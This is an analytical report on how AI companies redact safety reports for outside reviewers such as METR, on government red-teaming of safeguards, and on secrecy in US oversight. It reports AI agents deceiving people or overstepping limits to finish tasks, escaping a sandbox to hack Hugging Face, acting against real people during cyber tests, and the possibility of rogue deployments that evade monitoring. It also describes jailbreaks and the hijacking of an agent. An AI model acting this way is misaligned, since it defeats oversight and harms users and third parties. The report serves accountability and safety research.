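In the pilot, Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this to give readers some assurance that the cuts did not affect other parts of the text. Readers can't do this scope test themselves, because a paragraph deleted without a mark leaves no trace in the public version.

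Anthropic had labelled four of the five Opus 4.6 redactions "intellectual property protection" and the fifth "public safety reasons". METR accepted the four labels overall, but found that one of the passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. For the fifth, it preferred "public safety and operational security reasons". "Public safety" alone might suggest dangerous knowledge, such as details of a biological weapon. Adding "operational security" suggests that the passage would also help somebody get around the company's defences. If so, the fifth passage is the most likely to describe a safeguard.

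METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. It did not identify the passage that Anthropic could partly publish, so readers can't press for its release.

Redacted information can matter to a report's conclusions even when the redaction is justified. In the pilot, METR relied on Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective computing power (which also counts improvements in training methods) from earlier models to Opus 4, and on details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. These helped persuade METR that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessors and that the conclusions also held for Opus 4.1. METR agreed that the estimate and the details should be left out of the public report but recommended that Anthropic summarise them. The final public version mentioned that Anthropic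 had shared them.

The public had to trust METR for that step of the argument, and METR had to trust Anthropic because it could not directly verify the computing estimates.

The materiality test is also worded narrowly, since it covers only whether a redaction matters to METR's disagreements with the report. Redacting a passage that persuaded METR to agree would pass, even though a reader without that passage might have good reason to doubt the conclusion. In the pilot, METR disclosed such passages anyway, which suggests that it applied the test more broadly than the wording requires.

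### How private evidence changed the review

METR graded its objections to the Opus 4.6 report as minor, significant or critical, and reserved "critical" for those likely to affect the main conclusion. It had no critical objections. It also marked where private correspondence had led it to drop or downgrade an objection, so readers can see some of the secret evidence's effect on its objections.

The most detailed example concerns Anthropic's scan of the tasks on which it trains its models by trial and error, which looked for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. METR at first considered the description of this scan a significant problem. Anthropic then privately supplied more results and an account of its human review, and METR downgraded the objection to minor. In the same correspondence, METR learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, though Anthropic's staff had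 made a basic check that these looked no worse than the rest.

METR dropped two smaller objections. It had wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, and Anthropic privately explained why. It had also wanted evidence on whether the model's written reasoning mentions cheating when the model cheats on an impossible task. Anthropic replied that the reasoning generally does mention it, and METR accepted this.

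Private evidence could also make METR more doubtful. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that its goals were unlikely to differ dramatically. After learning more about the changes in scale and training, METR thought these changes might be too large for the older model's behaviour to offer strong assurance about the newer one.

Anthropic also told METR privately that its experiments with SHADE-Arena had methodological problems. In this test, a model tries to complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better at this than earlier models, but it told METR that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. It was right to draw both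 conclusions. Although this error made the model look more dangerous than it was, an error in another test could as easily make a model look safer.

METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones because of revisions Anthropic made between February and March. It also dropped one that private correspondence had already resolved. METR published both reviews and recommended the February one, because it covers the report as METR first received it. In the pilot, METR had published a review of only the final version, after significant issues had fallen from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine. Publishing the earlier review as well lets readers see how good the company's argument was before outside criticism, and the company can still correct its mistakes.

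### METR's verdict on Opus 4.6

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning on two main points.

The first concerned Anthropic's tests for harmful goals. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and METR thought Anthropic had not investigated this enough. METR also knew of low-severity misbehaviour that the tests had not caught, and suspected they had missed more. It was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment.

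METR also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff members believed that, with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But three of the 16 had originally thought this likely, and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

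METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. Outsiders can learn more about the safeguard from these figures than from a general statement that monitoring exists.

METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer of an unreleased model has no such record, so the private evidence has to be stronger.

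### Later reviews

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of another Anthropic document, the February 2026 risk report, which argued that Anthropic's models up to and including Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR again saw non-public material and published an original and an updated review, but its summary lists only a synopsis and an assessment of Anthropic's case, not a separate check of the redactions. The review also covered only automated research, so it could not reassure readers about an appendix that Anthropic had removed from the same report, along with its title.

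METR's verdict was harsher than in March. It agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. It would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone, but agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

Anthropic's August 2026 report led to two more reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based one of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on the internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but made no redactions. The reviewers expected different terms for future work because they had started before Anthropic announced wider access for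 independent evaluators.

METR had wider access for a review it published on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

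On the same day it published a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR state its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. (METR had attached a similar statement on redactions to its assessment of four companies' internal AI agents earlier in the year.)

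The redacted passages were central to METR's conclusions in November, whereas they had little influence in March. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that it had a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to make publicly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

In a letter of 27 November, a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland replied to the committee's chair on 4 December that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's findings, including that it was probably improving its models on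 well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. Its agreement makes the findings more credible, since a company has little reason to endorse an outsider's alarming conclusion that it knows to be wrong, but it doesn't let anyone else check the reasoning.

The August report also shows that a public version can mislead by its wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out its uncertainty.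 If no redaction mark shows such an omission, a reviewer will notice it only by comparing the two versions line by line.

### What the method can miss

METR's four tests apply only to text removed from a report, not to information that was never in it. METR stated that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave out each thing it had shared only in private correspondence. METR learned of the failed scans and the flaws in SHADE-Arena that way. Readers know about them because METR mentioned them in its review, under an agreement that let Anthropic check the text before publication. A company could keep redactions few and do well on all four tests by writing a vaguer report and answering questions in private, but the public would know less.

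METR read documents and asked good questions, but it took many of the answers on trust. On the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues, the Opus 4.6 review probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR saw unredacted safety documents, as an AAL-2 auditor would, but its account does not describe sampling logs and computing records, which AAL-2 also involves.

During the pilot, METR tried to check the checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, who reported nothing substantially inconsistent with the answers. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have had a 10% chance of reaching such a person, and ten interviews a 65% chance.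 METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of relevant breaches of its policy, but METR had no independent confirmation of this.

Anthropic's own staff provide another check. Anthropic made the redacted text of the Opus 4.6 report available to its technical employees, any of whom might notice a misleading redaction, though they would have to be willing to point it out.

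Anthropic also chose its reviewer. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, can request an external review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. There is some evidence that METR did not, since it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and Anthropic still gave it much greater access by the autumn. But this shows only how one company treated one reviewer, and a company that reacted badly to criticism could stop inviting reviewers.

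In March, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's whole review, but it apparently used its control over publication lightly. Its only redaction led METR to reword one minor objection that revealed too much about the changes between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and METR said that no major conclusion depended on the missing information. METR wanted to replace the general veto with a right to redact sensitive details. This change would matter most when the finding is bad, because the company could no longer suppress the whole review and would have to let the verdict be published.

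## METR's assessment of four companies' internal AI agents

In February 2026, METR began a larger project, which it called a pilot, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the companies had the right to approve the final text of the resulting Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May. METR said the companies had allowed more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations.

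METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports started from an argument that the company had written. This time METR chose the question, which was whether the AI agents at work inside the four companies could start operating outside human control. That makes the project mostly an evaluation, with some verification along the way. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is the right priority for now, because companies' public claims about such risks are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute cleanly. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views.)

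### How the project worked

METR assessed how each company used AI internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026, whether or not a release was coming. Most outside tests examine one model around the time of its release. A review timed to the announcement of Mythos Preview, for example, would have come six weeks after Anthropic began using the model internally. For risks from misalignment, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of a company much more promising than assessments of single models at release.

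Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. Some privately told METR about incidents in which agents had misbehaved.

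METR then prepared a private report for each company. The companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before planned publication, METR sent the companies a draft to notify them, not to seek their approval. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

A company could therefore remove facts from the report but not METR's conclusions. Suppose a company had told METR that its monitoring covered only half of its agents. The company could have kept that figure out of the report, but METR could still have concluded that monitoring in the industry was patchy. Readers would have had less evidence for that conclusion and would have needed to trust METR more. The industry-wide format probably made these terms easier to accept, since harsh criticism of four companies together embarrasses each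 of them less than harsh criticism of one company alone.

### What METR concluded

METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one, and how robust they could make it against a company's security and monitoring.

METR's main conclusion was that internal agents in February and March could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. For example, the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running while the company made a high-priority effort to shut it down.

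METR drew its evidence about means from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. METR found them much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary, skills an agent would need to keep a rogue deployment going once people were looking for it.

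The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to look as if they had. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent might still start a small rogue deployment for a short-sighted reason, such as getting more computing power for its task.

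As for opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. In a related exercise, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing some of its agent monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies also differed in how thoroughly they tracked their own computing use. Looser tracking would make it harder for a company to notice agents running without permission.

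METR thought that monitors that read a model's reasoning were likely to work, because the most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. It based this partly on statements by the companies that they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible. Such statements deserve some caution, since Anthropic had to correct a similar one during the 2025 pilot review. They also cover only intentional training, and Charnock and colleagues note that errors in setting up training can unintentionally put pressure on a model's reasoning.

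METR's conclusion was already nine weeks out of date when METR published it. METR expected agents to become able to set up considerably more robust rogue deployments in the following months. That summer, OpenAI's internal agents escaped a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face. The incident makes the first half of the conclusion, about small rogue deployments, hard to dismiss as speculation. It doesn't prove that METR's forecast was right, because breaking out of a sandbox is easier than setting up a rogue deployment that a company can't shut down.

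### The redaction summary statement

METR included a "redaction summary statement" near the top of the report about what the companies had removed. In it, METR says that, except where the report explicitly notes otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

If METR had relied heavily on a secret fact to reach its verdict, it should have said so at that point in the report. Readers who cannot see the removed text can therefore treat the published evidence as roughly the evidence that persuaded METR. METR could also issue a "qualified" statement, as a financial auditor does when accounts are partly wrong or impossible to check.

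The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgment. The statement therefore doesn't mean that the companies removed little. METR said that they had removed several interesting details that supported its key claims, and that it had neither qualified the statement nor noted these removals in the text.

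The statement is also about METR's conclusions, but a reader deciding whether to buy from one of the four companies might care a great deal about a detail that hardly affects a verdict on the whole industry. Unlike the four tests that METR applied to Anthropic's redactions, the statement covers only importance, so a reader can't learn from it whether a company had a good reason for removing something.

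Cotra wants readers to depend less on this kind of judgment. She thinks outsiders will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they should be able to see enough evidence to form their own view on hard scientific questions. Seeing the evidence would also let them judge the evaluator, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. She accepts that redactions to protect intellectual property make full openness impossible.

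METR has worked under several different arrangements in 2026, and its notices about redactions vary accordingly.

| Publication | Company's power over the text | What METR said about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March | Could veto the whole review | One, which no major conclusion depended on |
| Frontier Risk Report, May | No veto, but could redact or anonymise its own information, or leave before approving any | None important to the conclusions, except where noted |
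| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Could veto or redact any part | None |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, November | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Surprisingly, the reviews that a company could veto have the fewest redactions, likely in part because the reviewers saw less. By November, METR had much wider access and so knew far more secrets that Anthropic might want to remove. A notice that a company removed nothing is therefore less reassuring when the reviewers had little access.

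In the November study, METR had an explicit right to disclose important redactions, which is one improvement on the terms in May. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar terms for evaluators who work inside a company. The company would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction was material.

### Silent exit

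METR let any company leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until the company had approved some of its non-public information for the public report. METR prepared the private reports before the companies gave this approval, so a company could apparently learn what METR had found before deciding whether to be in the public report.

Nothing in METR's summary suggests that a company left, but companies can leave silently, so readers can't tell from the list of participants whether any did. For example, METR's website lists Amazon alongside the four participants as a company with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments, but Amazon isn't in the report. This doesn't show that Amazon withdrew, because it may have taken part in a different pilot.

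This biases what the public sees, because a company with a bad result has more reason to leave. Suppose that 100 companies join such assessments and 20 of them have weak safeguards. Half of the weak ones leave after reading their private reports. So do 5% of the 80 sound ones, for harmless reasons such as a legal problem or a shortage of staff. Then 10 weak and 4 sound companies leave, and the public reads about the other 86. Of those, 10 are weak, so the share of weak companies in the public reports is

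10 / 86 ≈ 12%,

although the true share among the companies that joined is 20%.

Ten of the 14 companies that left would be weak, so if exits were public, news of one would raise the probability that a company had weak safeguards from 20% to 71%. The public would therefore have good reason to want exits disclosed, but disclosure would give companies an equally good reason to refuse to join. It would also put the four sound companies that left under undeserved suspicion.

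The bias does little to weaken METR's finding that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, since a company that left because of a bad result would probably have strengthened it. The bias matters more for the finding that agents could not have made those deployments highly robust, because a missing company might have had more capable agents or worse defences than the four that stayed. METR's conclusion may well be right about those four companies but too optimistic about the industry.

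The option to withdraw gave companies some bargaining power, even if none of them used it. An evaluator that has spent months on a company's private report may hesitate to press an unwelcome point because it doesn't want to lose that company. But each company had to approve its information before METR wrote the public report, which limited this power because the company couldn't wait to see the final wording and then withdraw.

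METR said it offered silent exit because its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. The process was also new, and a company that couldn't predict the outcome would presumably be more willing to take part if it could leave without embarrassment. Without silent exit, METR might have had fewer companies to report on, or none. Offering it was reasonable for a first attempt, because the four companies provided access to internal models that outsiders rarely see. It would be harder to defend as a permanent rule, because the companies now know what such a report looks like, and those with the most to hide gain the most from being able to leave.

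METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability". Each company received a private report and could largely decide for itself how to respond to a bad finding. Charnock and colleagues suggest a firmer procedure for assessments inside a company. A senior employee would be formally accountable for the response, serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and the developer would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt.

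### METR's dependence on the companies

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its income comes mainly from donations, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. In the six months to August 2026 it raised about $71 million in commitments, according to METR's *Updates*. AI companies do give it a significant number of free tokens, the units in which they measure and charge for use of their models. If METR can't remove a conflict of interest, its policy is to disclose the conflict in its assessments.

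However, METR depends on the companies for access, which donors can't buy. It can examine an internal model only if the developer agrees and trusts it to protect confidential information. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation.

METR acknowledged that this affected the report. Besides offering silent exit, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, so it presumably contested few of them. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment.

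A careful reviewer would often drop such a claim anyway, so this last choice is not very worrying in itself. It would be a problem if METR had applied a lower standard to flattering claims, and readers can't check whether it did. The lack of comparisons probably harms the public more. Brundage and colleagues hope that customers and insurers will reward companies that do well in audits, but customers and insurers can't do that if METR avoids showing which company did better. A company with weak monitoring shares the blame with three others, so it has less reason to improve its monitoring.

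There is also evidence that METR will risk its relationships with companies. It published its harsh review of Anthropic's February risk report eleven days before the Frontier Risk Report, while Anthropic was one of the four participants. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR also warned the public that agents inside leading companies might be able to escape human control for a while. If good relations softened the report, they seem to have affected the details about individual companies more than the general warning. METR stood by its claims and conclusions, but said that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

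### The planned follow-up

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. By early December it had apparently not published a second report on the four companies. A report based on an autumn assessment could still appear, because the first came out about three months after its assessment period began.

In the meantime METR has examined individual companies in more depth. In October it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, similar to its test at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but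 argued that the arrangement fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the access that employees have.

These arrangements should give METR a much better view of two of the four companies. They don't replace the joint report, which also covered Google and Meta and assessed all four companies on the same question for the same month. A second joint report would make it harder for a company to drop out unnoticed, because readers know who took part in the first.

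## Government testers who see unpublished safeguards

Government testers have also seen safeguards that the public has not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tried to get past unreleased versions of the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block dangerous requests. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and by November 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

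### What the companies shared

All of this testing is voluntary. CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and NIST said it planned to work closely with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies. In September 2025, the companies described some of the results in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

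| | Anthropic, to both institutes | OpenAI, to AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Several early versions of its classifiers, then newer ones | Unreleased prototypes |
| Models | Versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected | Helpful-only versions |
| Documents | Safeguard design, known weaknesses, lists of prohibited requests | Safeguard design, internal policy on biological misuse |
| Live information | The scores that classifiers gave to messages | The written reasoning of its monitoring models |

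This access lets testers develop attacks much faster. They can first find a request that works on an unprotected model, then adapt it to get past increasingly strong defences. A classifier's score shows whether each change helped, whereas a real attacker learns only whether the message got through. OpenAI also switched off individual safeguards, and the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that AISI could test one part at a time.

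### What the testers found and the companies changed

The institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, some of them before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found that hidden instructions could mislead an early classifier and that classifiers missed some disguised requests. They also found universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past safeguards that work for many dangerous requests. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses. It restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

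AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 that August. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI retrained some classifiers, changed how it enforced its policies, and corrected settings that had let harmful material in or out without triggering a check.

CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. It found two flaws that it first thought were useless to an attacker, and a tester who stopped there would have reported that the product was safe. CAISI then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

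According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the biological safeguards had become substantially stronger. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but by the end this took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before he finished. Suppose an attacker needs 500 attempts and each carries a 1% chance of a ban. His chance of finishing on one account is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But if he can open a new account after each ban, the warnings protect much less.

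Most of what the public knows about these tests comes from the companies. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI had access to non-public tools and details of safeguards, and NIST confirms that its work led to concrete improvements. Both refer readers to the companies' posts for details, so the companies chose which weaknesses to describe. OpenAI does not say whether it fixed everything AISI reported. Still, the examples are specific and sometimes embarrassing, and the institutes could have objected to a false account.

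The tests were also narrow. While the institutes were attacking Anthropic's classifiers, the gap in the biological filters for its contractors went unnoticed. A tester can measure how well a filter works without knowing where the company uses it. The institutes saw more of the filters than an AAL-1 auditor would on the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues. But the published accounts don't describe any check of the company's wider practices, such as how it monitors its own internal agents.

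### What a government can add

Some dangers are hard for private testers to assess because the relevant knowledge is secret. For instance, a company that wants to block questions about nuclear weapons can't easily tell a harmless physics question from a dangerous one without information its staff aren't allowed to have. Anthropic built a nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the company already uses the classifier on conversations with Claude, and early data suggest it works well.

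Government testers can also hold security clearances and use intelligence about real attackers. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing in classified environments. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that developers may supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and that staff from across the US government can take part in the testing.

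Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither needs a fee from the company it tests. This removes one conflict of interest, but the institutes, like METR, still depend on the companies for access. CAISI is also short of money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

Sharing dangerous models with a government also creates a risk. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents it was testing for hacking ability had used their internet access to act against real people, well beyond their task. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, and by October it could resume most of its work.

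### Access without a legal right

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, whereas the European Commission can demand access under EU law. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but warns that it relies on companies' goodwill.

A voluntary testing arrangement can fail even when the company and the tester both want it to continue. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, which had never happened with an earlier model. Jones (2026) reported this on 9 September in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Two weeks later it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models from the British until US agencies had tested them. An official explained that the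 companies were American and that the government wanted to secure US systems first (Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The White House reversed itself 17 days after the news broke.

CAISI has no general power to compel access either, and the public now learns less from it. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties could bring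 the centre more influence and money.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

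A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help the government choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement. Legal analysts at Just Security argued that the president couldn't have imposed one without authority from Congress.

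The order mainly covers what a model can do rather than how well its developer guards it. A company could take part fully without revealing how it monitors its internal agents or who can use its unreleased models. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate" and have no duty to publish them. The order also has no procedure for handling a bad result, though EY expected officials to raise concerns with developers in confidence.

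The government soon used stronger powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). The department agreed to let them return around the start of July. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". The government did not approve a wide release until July.

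The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework but would not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework itself is not classified, although its benchmarks and thresholds are, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. In September the administration added a separate voluntary safety accord with leading AI companies.

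### Secrecy inside the government

If a government agency reviews a company's secrets and then keeps its own rules and findings secret, the public may be no better informed than before. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* goes further, arguing that the government now decides in near-total secrecy which models companies may release, and that a president could use this power to reward friends or punish enemies. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon contract. When Trump signed the order, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute had a similar worry about the NSA director's discretion (O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order*).

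The Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only", which the events of June support only in part. The framework didn't exist until August, so the export controls can't have been a penalty for refusing to join it. But they showed every developer what the government could do to a company whose model worried it, and OpenAI agreed to limit its own release two weeks later.

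Another complaint is that nobody outside can catch the NSA director's mistakes, because the director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres with cleared staff check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres take no money from AI developers but work under contract to the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

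Defenders of classified testing can reply that some secrecy is unavoidable. Publishing a set of hacking tests could teach attackers something and let developers train their models to pass it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* adds that any workable mandatory review system would need a government benchmark for dangerous abilities, which the order begins to build. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

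A secret that only the company knows also differs from one it shares with somebody who has a reason to look for faults. The 2025 tests led to repairs, although the public learned about them only afterwards and in outline. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, wants safety benchmarks to be public and interpretable. That would let outsiders check the state's judgement, but it is hard to achieve for tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons.

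These replies justify secret test questions much better than secret rules. An attacker would gain little from knowing how long a review lasts, who can see the results or how a company can appeal. The White House hasn't classified the framework, and it let three of the companies concerned read a draft, so security is a weak reason for keeping it from everyone else. The government could also publish how many models it tested, how many raised concerns and whether the developers fixed the problems, without describing any weaknesses.

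Legislation could settle some of this. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure of any restriction on a model and to let courts review it. As of 4 December 2026, three major bills before Congress would create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One, the MONITOR Act, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach by requiring approval before release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*). Such a law would give the government's power a stronger legal basis, but the public would still learn little about the safeguards unless the law also required the regulator to publish its findings.

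## Ways to inspect secret material without leaking it

Each outsider who sees a company's secrets is one more person who could leak them, and companies give this as a reason for refusing access. In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report on how AI developers can more safely let outsiders test their models. The report drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts from AI companies, testing organisations, government and civil society. Google supported the project.

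The report covers private evaluators and independent researchers who test closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. It doesn't cover government regulators.

### The threats

Hurel and colleagues list seven risks that can come with outside access:

- **Model theft:** someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers, which is called distillation.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model.
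- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a hidden backdoor.
- **Jailbreak:** someone finds a way past the safety controls.
- **Accidental exposure:** someone leaks material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** a thief gets hold of an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's access continues after the work ends, and someone exploits it.

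They treat an eighth, the use of a model to cause harm in the world, as a possible result of the others.

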